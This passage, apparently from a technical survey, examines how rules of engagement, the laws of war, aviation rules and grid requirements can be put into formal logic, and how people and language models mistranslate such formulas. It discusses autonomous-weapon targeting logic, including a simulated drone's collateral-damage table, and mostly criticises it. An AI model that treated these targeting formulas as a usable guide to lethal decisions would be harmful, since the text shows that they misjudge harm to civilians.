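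The handbook takes what it calls a "restrictive" approach: if the rules don't mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it, apart from self-defence. The overall structure is roughly this:

```
permitted(act)  if   lawful(act)
                and  (    act is self-defence
                      or  ( a measure in force permits act
                            and no measure in force forbids it ) )
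```

This simplifies the position on self-defence, since some countries let commanders limit it. A retained measure counts as "in force" only after the approval.

Temporal logic has the opposite default. A trace satisfies an STL formula unless the formula excludes it, so any behavior the author forgot to prohibit is allowed. To reproduce the handbook's approach, an engineer has to write the general prohibition and then list the permissions as exceptions.

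### Why temporal logic has no word for "may"

Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. Its basic operator is O, for "it is obligatory that". An act p is forbidden if O(not p) holds, and permitted, written P(p), if it is not forbidden. In the standard account, O(p) means p happens in every acceptable course of events, and P(p) means it happens in at least one. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, identifies deontic logic as a way to formalise the prohibitions, permissions and obligations in the laws of war.

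Suppose a ship's rules permit it to fire on hostile vessels inside a zone and forbid all other fire. There are two obvious translations into temporal logic:

```
G ( hostile vessel in zone  →  fire )
G ( fire  →  hostile vessel in zone )
```

The first formula is too strong because it makes firing a duty. The second expresses the prohibition but omits the permission. A ship under orders never to fire would satisfy it on every trace, so the formula cannot distinguish a crew that may fire from one that may not.

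A formula about a single trace cannot express a ship's permission to fire, because both firing and holding fire are consistent with that permission. The permission concerns the whole set of acceptable traces and requires that at least one of them include firing. Some temporal logics can express that a system is able to reach a certain state, but this does not express permission either, since a faulty drone is able to do many things that its rules forbid.

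If a blocking filter enforces the rules, engineers can still test a permission by submitting a permitted request and checking that the filter accepts it. If they tested only the prohibitions, a filter that refuses everything would pass.

### Gentle murder and proportionate force

Some duties apply only after someone has broken another duty. In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester showed that such duties cause trouble for standard deontic logic. In his example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. Both statements seem reasonable, and the second does not excuse the murder. Yet if Smith commits the murder, the logic produces a contradiction.

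The same thing happens with the instruction "do not use force; if force is used, it must be proportionate":

```
1.  O (not force)
2.  force → O (proportionate force)
3.  force
4.  O (proportionate force)     from 2 and 3
5.  O (force)                   from 4
```

Line 5 follows because, in standard deontic logic, if p logically implies q, then a duty to do p implies a duty to do q. Proportionate force is a kind of force, so a duty to use proportionate force implies a duty to use force. That contradicts line 1, and the logic does not allow contradictory duties.

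Putting the whole condition inside the duty, as in O(force → proportionate), avoids the contradiction, but the new formula is trivially true when force is forbidden. In that case no acceptable course of events includes force, so every statement of the form "if force, then ..." is true in every acceptable course. O(force → disproportionate) therefore also holds.

The temporal version cannot distinguish a minor violation from a severe one. The formula G(not force) already implies G(force → proportionate), so adding the second formula changes nothing. After a single unauthorised shot, the combined specification is false, and it stays false whether the unit then stops firing or destroys a village.

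Conditional obligation solves the problem. O(q | p) means that q holds in the best of the cases where p holds. The author ranks no force above proportionate force, and proportionate force above disproportionate force. O(not force) is then true overall, and O(proportionate | force) is true among the cases with force. The most that follows about force itself is O(force | force), which is harmless. The simplest equivalent in a monitor is to check each clause separately and report which ones failed.

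The problem arises only when force breaks a rule. If the rules permit force in self-defence, a soldier who fires in self-defence has broken no duty, and the proportionality requirement is an ordinary condition on a permitted act. An engineer therefore has to know whether each "if force is used" clause refers to an exception or a breach.

### Exceptions that can be overridden

In classical logic, adding a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If a rule forbids all fire near a bridge, learning that the unit is under attack doesn't remove the prohibition, so the author has to write every exception into the rule beforehand. A defeasible rule holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule overrides it, which is closer to how lawyers and officers write rules.

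Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a language for such rules called SLEEC, after the initials of those five kinds of requirement. Its examples are civilian, but the structure suits rules of engagement. One rule for a firefighting drone reads:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
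  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

Normally the drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, because the alarm would be antisocial at close range. If the temperature is above 35 °C, there is probably a fire, and the drone may film without sounding the alarm or flying home.

If several exceptions apply, the language gives priority to the last one listed. So at 40 °C the alarm is not required even if nobody is nearby, although someone might read the temperature clause as an exception only to the clause about people.

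"Within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the deadline is missed. In "then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome", the duty to go home applies only if the alarm has not been sounded within 2 seconds. The two duties do not contradict each other because the second begins after the first has expired. This does not help with gentle murder or proportionate force, where the second duty concerns how the forbidden act itself is carried out.

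The tool translates the rules into a formal model and checks them in pairs. Two rules conflict if they can lead to a dead end, where it is impossible to obey both. One rule requires the drone to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after an alarm. In the sequence the tool found, the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the drone has to go home but is still forbidden to. It could have avoided the conflict by leaving in the first 13 seconds. The check finds dead ends that are possible under the rules, including some that a well-designed drone would never reach.

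A rule is redundant if another already implies it. For example, "sound the alarm within 2 seconds if a person is nearby" makes "sound the alarm if a person is nearby" redundant.

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology to write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. The numbers include some rules that the researchers added.

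| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules before checking | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Relevant rules that the robot's design broke | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

The experts agreed that every reported problem was real, though the dressing robot's conflicts arose largely because experts wrote the same rule using different names for the same action. These sets of rules were small, and the people who wrote them could talk to each other. A multinational force combines rules from several governments, so a similar check would probably find more problems.

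SLEEC would need changes before anyone could use it for rules of engagement. It does not allow prohibitions without a time limit, such as "Never attack a hospital", because they would disable an action permanently. The tool also never checks the whole set of rules at once. It takes inputs such as "personNearby" as given, and a "hostileIntent" input could be declared just as easily, but its value would be much harder to determine.

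### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to encode the laws of war in a machine is the ethical governor, a blocking filter between a robot's control software and its weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech built it in simulation in the late 2000s with US Army funding. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed.

The governor stores each rule as a record. The record contains a type (prohibition or obligation), the rule's origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, descriptions for human readers, and a logical formula. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and the design requires two people to authorise a change to them. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory for each mission. The prohibition on attacks near cultural property has this formula:

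```
TargetDiscriminated  AND  TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

"Discriminated" here means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. The whole decision works like this:

```
engage  if   the target is sufficiently identified
        and  no active prohibition applies
        and  at least one active obligation applies
        and  some weapon and release position keeps the damage acceptable
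```

Like the Sanremo handbook, the governor forbids attacks by default, but it is stricter because it holds fire unless a rule obliges it to attack. Permission alone is never enough. This protects against unnecessary attacks but removes the discretion that a permission normally gives. Someone has to rewrite a permission such as "you may engage convoys" as the obligation "enemy convoys must be engaged", the wording used in the demonstration, before the governor can fire.

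For the last condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would cause the least damage. It then consults a table that sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage. Necessity level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 permits low damage, levels 3 and 4 permit medium damage, and level 5 permits high damage. If no release position is acceptable, the governor tries less effective weapons and stops when none are left. Arkin's team described the table's values as purely hypothetical. Even so, the table permits any level of damage for a top-priority target, whereas the legal test can rule out an attack on any target.

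The team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers attend a funeral inside a zone where the drone may attack. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

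In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The obligation to engage convoys applies, and no prohibition covers the convoy itself. The governor rejects release positions where the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments, and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. Because the targets have a necessity of 2, the governor treats those possible deaths as "low" collateral damage.

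The prohibition on damaging hospitals is also narrower than it looks, because the governor tested only whether the hospital was inside the area of structural damage. In the team's illustrative figures, the bomb causes structural damage within 500 feet but harms non-combatants up to 2,000 feet away. A strike 1,000 feet from a hospital would not violate the prohibition, and the patients would count only in the casualty estimate.

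These demonstrations show that the governor applies its rules correctly once it has the inputs, but they do not test whether the inputs would be accurate in practice. The simulation gave the drone the hospital's location and the identities of the enemies, and the design explicitly assumes that future systems will identify targets accurately. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US military would use the architecture.

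The convoy scenario has since reappeared in research for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its *ASIMOV* programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024).

In one of these projects, Arkin and colleagues break the claim that a weapon "acts ethically" into smaller claims until each can be tested with evidence from many simulated versions of a mission. They then give a score for each of five principles. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum, and letters mark ethical abilities that go beyond the law. The paper describes the method but reports no results, so it does not show that the scores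 predict behaviour in combat.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models follow the legal and ethical rules of military operations, which general safety benchmarks do not cover. Both projects measure behaviour on a set of cases, so neither kind of score can establish that a system never breaks a rule.

### Formulas for proportionality and minimising harm

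The governor uses a table to decide how much damage is acceptable. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose formulas instead. It is a position paper, and they built nothing. They write MA for the military advantage expected from an attack, IH for the expected incidental harm to civilians, and p for the most harm that is acceptable per unit of advantage. Two of their tests are:

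```
proportionality:   an attack is legal if  IH / MA ≤ p
minimisation:      choose the attack with the smallest  IH / MA
```

Suppose a commander can use a missile or a bomb, with these invented scores:

| Option | MA | IH | IH / MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bomb | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |

If p is 0.3, both are legal, and the minimisation formula selects the bomb, which does four times as much harm, because it minimises harm per unit of advantage rather than harm itself. Kwik and colleagues defend some balancing of harm against advantage, because the law requires only feasible precautions and commanders may reject one that sacrifices too much advantage. But the formula goes further, since it can select the more harmful attack even when the less harmful one would be good enough.

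A third test covers the choice between targets that offer a similar advantage, where the law requires the attack with the least danger to civilians:

```
for every pair x, y:
    if  MA(x) ≈ MA(y)  and  IH(x) < IH(y)   then select x   else select y
```

This goes wrong when the advantages differ. For the missile and the bomb, the formula selects the bomb when x is the missile, and the missile when x is the bomb. Since it applies to every pair in both orders, it selects both. A safer version would reject y when the condition holds and otherwise do nothing.

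These faults are easy to fix, but determining the numbers is harder. In the proposal, software first predicts the possible results of each attack and their probabilities. Human annotators score each kind of result for values such as military advantage and the lives of civilians. A machine-learning model learns to imitate their scoring, and the system averages the scores, weighted by probability. The commander supplies the minimum military advantage as a set of thresholds. The paper does not explain who would choose p.

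Small changes in these inputs can reverse the answer. If the annotators had scored the bomb's harm at 6 instead of 4, its ratio would be 0.30 and the system would choose the missile. If p were 0.22, the missile would be illegal and the bomb legal.

Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be transparent but would allow neural networks to produce the scores, partly because the law already treats these assessments as subjective. That seems a weak basis for accountability, because an investigator could confirm that 0.20 is less than 0.3 but would learn little about why the harm scored 4.

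### Aviation rules turned into verified properties

Rules for civilian aircraft are the closest case in which researchers have taken real regulations and proved that an autonomous system follows them. Britain's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, selected three rules that were clear and relevant to a simple flight:

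| Rule | Property |
|---|---|
| Aircraft that approach head-on must each turn right | G (object approaching → direction is right) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | G (changing heading, near aerodrome, not told otherwise, no object approaching → direction is not right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | G (taxiing → has clearance to taxi) |

The model leaves out most of the text because some rules are ambiguous, some rely on ideas such as likelihood or the other pilot's intention, and some involve heights and distances that the model does not include.

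The first two rules can conflict if another aircraft approaches near an aerodrome. The condition "no object approaching" resolves the conflict by writing the exception into the weaker rule. This is the classical alternative to using a defeasible rule. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a model, confirmed all three properties in milliseconds.

The researchers then built a more capable controller that reasons with beliefs and goals. Checking it took minutes or hours per property. They removed its preference for avoiding collisions over navigating, to imitate a programming error, and the checker found the fault. In this version, the printed formula for left turns lacks the exception for an approaching object, so the two turning rules can both hold only if the model never reaches the situation where they conflict.

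Webster and colleagues also had to handle an exception that is not in the text of the rules. If the other aircraft starts to turn to its own left, a good pilot also turns left, because turning right would increase the risk of a collision. Once the controller could do this, it violated the property about turning right, so they made the property depend on the other aircraft's intention. They argue that this is consistent with the rules, which pilots always interpret with "airmanship". The change is sensible, but it means the researchers, rather than the regulator, decided what the rule requires.

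Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship. The remaining one is a second version of one of the seven. Three different rules received the same formula:

```
G ( believes there is an intruder aircraft  →  F  believes it is in the emergency-avoid phase )
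```

The three rules are to turn right when approaching head-on, to take "all possible measures" against a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. Webster and colleagues translate "all possible measures" as switching to the emergency phase, because that is the only measure available to their controller. This proves that the aircraft does everything its designers enabled it to do, but a regulator might ask whether they should have enabled more. The formula sets no deadline, so an aircraft that switches phase after the collision satisfies it. The formula also depends on the controller's beliefs, and the researchers assume that its sensors are always accurate.

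Another rule forbids an aircraft to depart if it cannot contact its destination by radio and the forecasts indicate poor visibility or low cloud on arrival. The formula is safe but stricter than the rule, because after one such forecast it requires the aircraft to stay parked forever, even if the weather clears an hour later.

The second version of the 500-foot separation rule is closer to the real requirement because its model includes distances. The property is that the controller never believes the separation is below 500 feet, and the model adds that belief whenever it is true. The checker confirmed this for about a thousand sensor ranges between 16,700 and 20,000 feet. Every check used one scenario, in which a single aircraft approaches head-on at the same height. The regulation itself covers any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and lets the aviation authority grant exceptions.

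This is progress on a difficult text, and the method can catch design errors. But the researchers chose rules that suited the method. Rules of engagement contain fewer such rules, and their most important terms are the kind that the first aviation study left out.

### Does the formula make the judgement or only move it?

The main objection to formalising the laws of war can be set out as an argument:

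1. Distinction and proportionality require judgement about the particular situation.
2. A computer can evaluate a predicate only from data, such as sensor readings and stored information.
3. No calculation that someone fixes in advance will match that judgement in every situation.
4. A formula for these rules therefore does not make the judgement. It takes the judgement as an input from whoever chose the data, the scores and the thresholds.

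Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, report that governments and experts disagree about whether a weapon system may assess targets itself. Some see this as a technical question and would allow it where the system can reliably identify a certain kind of target in a certain environment, in line with its user's intentions. Others think the law requires a human to judge, however good the technology becomes.

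The technical camp is right that the difficulty varies. Telling military aircraft from civilian aircraft is much easier than recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender or that a civilian has joined the fighting, so the third premise may be false in practice for some tasks. The premise is more convincing for proportionality, because the value of destroying a bridge depends on the state of the whole campaign, which the weapon's sensors do not observe.

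If the law does require a human to judge, then leaving the decision to a formula would break the law even if the formula always gave the right answer, because the objection would be about who makes the decision. Lawyers have to settle whether the law requires this, since improving the specification would not answer that question.

The conclusion fits all three attempts. The governor's rules depend on "TargetDiscriminated", the proportionality formula on annotators' scores, and the aviation property on a designer's view of "all possible measures". Moving a judgement can help, however, because lawyers who set a threshold before a mission have more time than a soldier under fire, and others can inspect their choice. But the lawyers know less about the situation in which the weapon will act.

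One reply is to formalise only the limits that need little judgement, such as areas, times, weapon types and lists of protected sites. The aviation researchers did this, and it works well for prohibitions. It works much less well for permissions, because a location is rarely sufficient reason to attack, even though it can be sufficient reason not to. Some governments presume that anyone inside an area of heavy fighting is a lawful target, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that relying on such indicators alone is arguably not enough to meet the legal obligations.

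Another reply is to let a person supply the judgement and have the machine check that it exists:

```
G ( attack  →  a commander's approval covers this target, place and time
               and nobody has cancelled it
               and the facts it relied on still hold )
```

This resembles both a retained measure in the Sanremo handbook and the override procedure for blocked trades. Most of it is easy to compute, but the last line is difficult because the law requires an attacker to cancel an attack if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. The commander would have to state those assumptions in a form that a sensor can check, such as "no more than two vehicles within 300 metres". The attack would then stop if a bus arrived after the approval, but not if something changed that nobody had thought to list.

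A third possibility is to require the system to refuse whenever there is doubt. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and the governor's certainty threshold works similarly, but it still permits errors. If a system's certainty is accurate, about 50 of every 1,000 people it labels as combatants with 95 percent certainty are not combatants. Many image classifiers also assign more certainty than their accuracy justifies, especially in conditions unlike their training data, so the system may meet the threshold in cases where it should refuse.

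Not firing is easiest to justify where the rules only permit a weapon to fire, because leaving a permission unused breaks no rule. It is harder to justify where the rules impose a duty, such as protecting a convoy of refugees, because it may leave the refugees undefended.

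## Whether a formula says what its author meant

A formula can be proved or monitored perfectly and still state the wrong rule. The British frequency formula, for example, allowed the frequency to fall too fast. Until recently, a proof took experts years to write, so few projects got far enough for a wrong formula to be their main problem. Proofs take much less work with language models, but it is still hard to tell whether the proved formula is the intended one. In experiments, people were bad at judging formulas, and language models often change a requirement's meaning when they translate it into logic.

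### Cheap proofs and costly statements

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved them. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

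EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs cover inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, adds that they cover only single-threaded programs and relays Anthropic's warning that each guarantee extends only to the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The work still found bugs that testers had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that took about 64 MB of data to trigger.

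"Never crashes" is an unusually easy property to choose because almost every program should have it. But a decompression library that never crashes could still return the wrong file every time. Engineers have no equivalent ready-made property for grids, trading desks and weapons.

Proof writing suits language models because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page proof that OpenAI's system formalised in 17 hours. The estimate is rough and compares human labour with machine running time, but the difference would be huge even if the estimate were far off.

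A proof checker cannot reject a wrong statement the way it rejects a wrong proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when Claude formalised the proof, a program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. That check was possible because mathematicians had already written the statement formally, whereas nobody has a reference formula for a "tolerable" frequency excursion on a power grid.

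Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but they support it with evidence. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database. Claude returned essentially the published description of Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Formal models written by leading language models scored near 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

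In another example, researchers gave a translation model a deliberately false step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model's formal version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable.

A mistake in units can make a grid specification pass every trace. Suppose the formula starts "G (loss > 1000 → ...)", where the author means 1,000 megawatts but the signal is in gigawatts. The condition never becomes true, so even a trace of a blackout passes. An engineer can catch this by asking a solver for a trace in which the condition occurs and checking whether the loss is realistic.

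Reviewing statements now takes up much of the human time. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of a cryptography company's human labour went into the statements and definitions, with dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to read a thousand lines. A proved statement can also come to differ from the software that people run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code. Anthropic does not promise that the three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

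### Restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) spares engineers from writing formulas. They write each requirement in a restricted English with fixed fields, and the tool generates the formula. For the recovery of a grid after a large loss, the fields could be:

| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode or phase in which the requirement applies | Left out, so it always applies |
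| Condition | What triggers the requirement | Upon large_loss |
| Component | What has to comply | the grid shall |
| Timing | When the response has to happen | within 60 seconds |
| Response | What has to be true | satisfy frequency >= 49.5 |

FRET chooses a template according to the scope, the type of condition and the timing, and then fills in the details. "Upon" means the moment when the condition changes from false to true, whereas "whenever" covers every moment at which it is true. In the notation used for STL, the result is roughly:

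```
G ( large_loss becomes true  →  F[0, 60 s] (frequency ≥ 49.5) )
```

In this sentence, "within" means at some moment in the window, so the formula is already true at the instant of the loss. The literal translation of the recovery deadline has the same flaw. Changing "within" to "after" is worse, because in FRET "after 60 seconds" means that the response must be false for the first 60 seconds and true immediately afterwards. A grid that recovers in 20 seconds would break that rule.

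A version that works needs an extra signal, the number of seconds since the last large loss:

```
Whenever seconds_since_loss >= 60 the grid shall immediately satisfy frequency >= 49.5

G ( seconds_since_loss ≥ 60  →  frequency ≥ 49.5 )
```

Because the count restarts at each loss, this version also suspends the requirement for a minute after a second loss, which the earlier repaired formula could not do. FRET ensures that the formula matches the documented meaning of the sentence. The author still has to know that meaning, and the everyday sense of "within" or "after" can mislead. To help, FRET describes each requirement in words and diagrams and lets the author try it on example traces.

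In 2025 Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues extended FRET's language to requirements with probabilities, which the tool translates into a probabilistic temporal logic. They supported the translation with automated tests and a formal proof. Probabilities create a new opportunity for error, because the author has to decide what the probability applies to. "The grid recovers with a probability of at least 95 percent" could mean either of these:

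```
G[0, 1 year] ( loss  →  P≥0.95 (grid recovers) )
P≥0.95 ( G[0, 1 year] ( loss  →  grid recovers ) )
```

The first formula requires a 95 percent chance of recovery from each loss, while the second requires a 95 percent chance that the grid recovers from every loss in the year. If a year contains ten independent losses, each with exactly a 95 percent chance of recovery, the first formula holds, but the chance of recovering from all ten is only about 60 percent.

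### Whether people can judge a formula

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the common claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. They showed 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, sets of STL constraints for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid of squares. The participants had to decide whether each set would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task.

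Participants' accuracy averaged 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. This bias is serious because a reviewer's job is to find the invalid ones. Participants were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a formula is correct. Those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

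Hurley, Paleja and colleagues followed this up in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) by testing active learning, in which people work through a problem instead of only reading about it. One group used active learning, another also received feedback, and a third had neither. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly, so the improvement over the 2023 result is not evidence that active learning helped. Both experiments used a game, and a grid engineer might do better with a frequency limit, but that would need a separate test.

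*Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), examines the mistakes people make with LTL. Over two years, the team ran three written surveys and one round in which participants talked through their answers. The participants, who included students and researchers in fields such as formal methods and robotics, translated LTL formulas into English, translated English into LTL, and judged whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. They made the most errors when writing formulas from English, which is how specifications are produced.

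Some participants left out "always". The formula "alarm → F reset" looks like a standing rule, but without a G in front it applies only to the first moment of the trace. Others misread "until". Take the order "hold fire until you have approval":

```
(not fire) U approval
```

In standard temporal logic, this formula requires approval to arrive eventually. If approval never arrives and the crew never fires, the crew has followed the order but the trace violates the formula. The author needs "weak until", usually written W, which also allows the crew to hold fire forever.

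### How language models mistranslate requirements

Language models can draft formulas for people who don't know formal logic. The models make three kinds of errors. A syntax error makes the formula unreadable to any tool, so it is caught immediately. In a grounding error, the model links a word to the wrong system variable. In an error of meaning, it uses the right variables but the wrong operators, numbers or time windows. Formulas with either of the last two errors run normally but give wrong verdicts.

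Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, scored several of these separately on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. Their translator, Req2LTL, asks a language model to break the sentence into a tree of conditions and time phrases. Fixed rules then convert the tree into LTL, which prevents syntax errors. All the results below use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date:

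| Method | Valid syntax | Basic statements found | Whole formula correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 89.3% | 98.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o with NL2TL, an earlier method | 94.6% | 98.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with Req2LTL | 100% | 99.5% | 88.4% |

The model almost always found the pieces of a requirement but often assembled them wrongly. "Correct" here means equivalent to a reference formula that experts wrote and a senior engineer reviewed, and one of the published references is questionable. The requirement says that an angle shall be the weighted average of readings from two navigation modules, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Simplified, the two formulas are:

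```
GPT-4o:     G ( dual and not single and not gps  →  angle = average )
reference:  G ( dual  →  ( (angle = average) U (single or gps) ) )
```

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's answer as wrong, but their reference formula requires a switch or a GPS signal to come eventually, which the English requirement does not. A spacecraft that averaged the two modules correctly for its whole mission would violate the reference formula. This is the same misunderstanding of "until" that Greenman and colleagues found in people, and GPT-4o's formula is arguably closer to the requirement. The scores therefore measure agreement with the annotators, who also make mistakes. The test also left out requirements with explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. So it gives little guidance on frequency limits.

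*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) focuses on grounding, which means matching the words of an instruction to the names a system uses. One of its examples tells a robot to find the bookbag and deliver it to shipping, but the robot's software calls these "backpack" and "loading_dock". Many translators leave placeholders in the formula and assume that someone will fill them in correctly. GinSign first chooses an action from the system's list and then considers only objects of the type that the action accepts.

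In three test domains, the earlier system Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time. When the choice of variables was also scored, its accuracy fell to between 39 and 74 percent, while GinSign's was 93 to 98 percent. But the test domains had only 4 to 7 actions and 44 to 175 objects, and GinSign does not yet handle numbers or time limits.

Choosing the variable can be harder in trading. "Exposure" could mean any of the four totals that Cboe calculates or the worst-case figure, and these can differ by millions of dollars for the same set of orders. The right choice depends on how each total treats open orders, which is hard to tell from the similar names.

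Numbers and units are the subject of Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*. Their system trains a small language model to hand calculations to simple tools. A requirement that an aircraft be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes:

```
F[0, 1800] ( altitude > 3048.0  and  speed ≥ 102.89 )
```

Their benchmark, STL-Bench, has 28,880 pairs of requirements and formulas in English and Chinese, and 73 percent of them need a calculation. On the English part, ReasonSTL scored 51 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 percent in an automatic comparison with the reference formulas. People then judged 100 English answers from each system, accepting harmless differences in wording and naming. Both systems got the meaning right in 53 percent of these answers, so ReasonSTL's lead came mostly from matching the expected format. Newer models may well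 do better.

The automatic comparison can also be too lenient, because it ignores differences of up to 0.1 in thresholds and time limits. A difference of 0.1 is negligible for an altitude in metres, but the comparison would also treat a frequency limit of 49.4 Hz as equal to 49.5 Hz.

Some of ReasonSTL's remaining failures involve ambiguous events. In the rule "if frequency drops below 49.5 Hz, start a reserve unit within 5 seconds", "drops below" could mean the moment of crossing, in which case a one-minute dip requires one start. It could also mean the state of being below 49.5 Hz, which would require a new start at least every 5 seconds until the frequency recovers. FRET makes the author choose between these meanings by writing "upon" or "whenever", but a language model may use either one without indicating which.

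### Reading the formula back

The person who wrote a requirement may be unable to read STL but can usually tell whether an English sentence matches what they meant. The translator in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) relies on this. A language model writes a formula, and the system translates it back into plain language. The user then accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

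In one example, a user wants a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula is F[0, 300] (blind closed), which the system explains as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model replaces F with G.

Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, factory vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89 percent correctly at the first attempt. With feedback, the four strongest reached 98.0 to 99.2 percent. The strongest model reached 99.5 percent when the feedback explained the error, but 89.9 percent when the feedback indicated only that the answer was wrong.

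Feedback was not enough for weak models to produce correct formulas. One small model, given a four-part instruction for a delivery robot, misread 15 minutes as 15 seconds. It eventually corrected that part, but after ten rounds it still left out the pickup, the delivery deadline and the speed limit, even though the explanations had revealed every omission.

In these benchmark runs, another language model played the user, deciding when to accept a formula and what to correct. Experts then audited 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct. Plain-language explanations seemed to make judging easier. Automated judges agreed with experts on 398 of 400 cases (99.5 percent) when they used the explanations, and on 92.8 to 94.4 percent when they compared the requirement directly with the formula. But the explanation method combined three models and each direct comparison used one, so the extra models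 may explain some of the difference.

The study with real users tested all seven models on 40 requirements, for a total of 280 sessions. Users accepted a formula in 202 of them: 154 of 160 with the four strongest models and 48 of 120 with the three weakest. The accepted formulas were not necessarily correct, and participants in the Lincoln Laboratory study tended to approve invalid specifications. The study would also need to measure how often real users accept a wrong formula after reading a clear explanation of it.

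A faithful explanation can also leave a gap in the formula easy to miss. One clause of the British frequency formula reads, in plain language, "At some moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the event, it is true that the frequency will stay between 49.5 and 50.2 Hz from 30 to 60 seconds later." The formula sets no limit on the frequency from 10 to 60 seconds after the event, but the explanation never mentions that period, so the reader has to notice the omission.

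### Showing traces and testing differences

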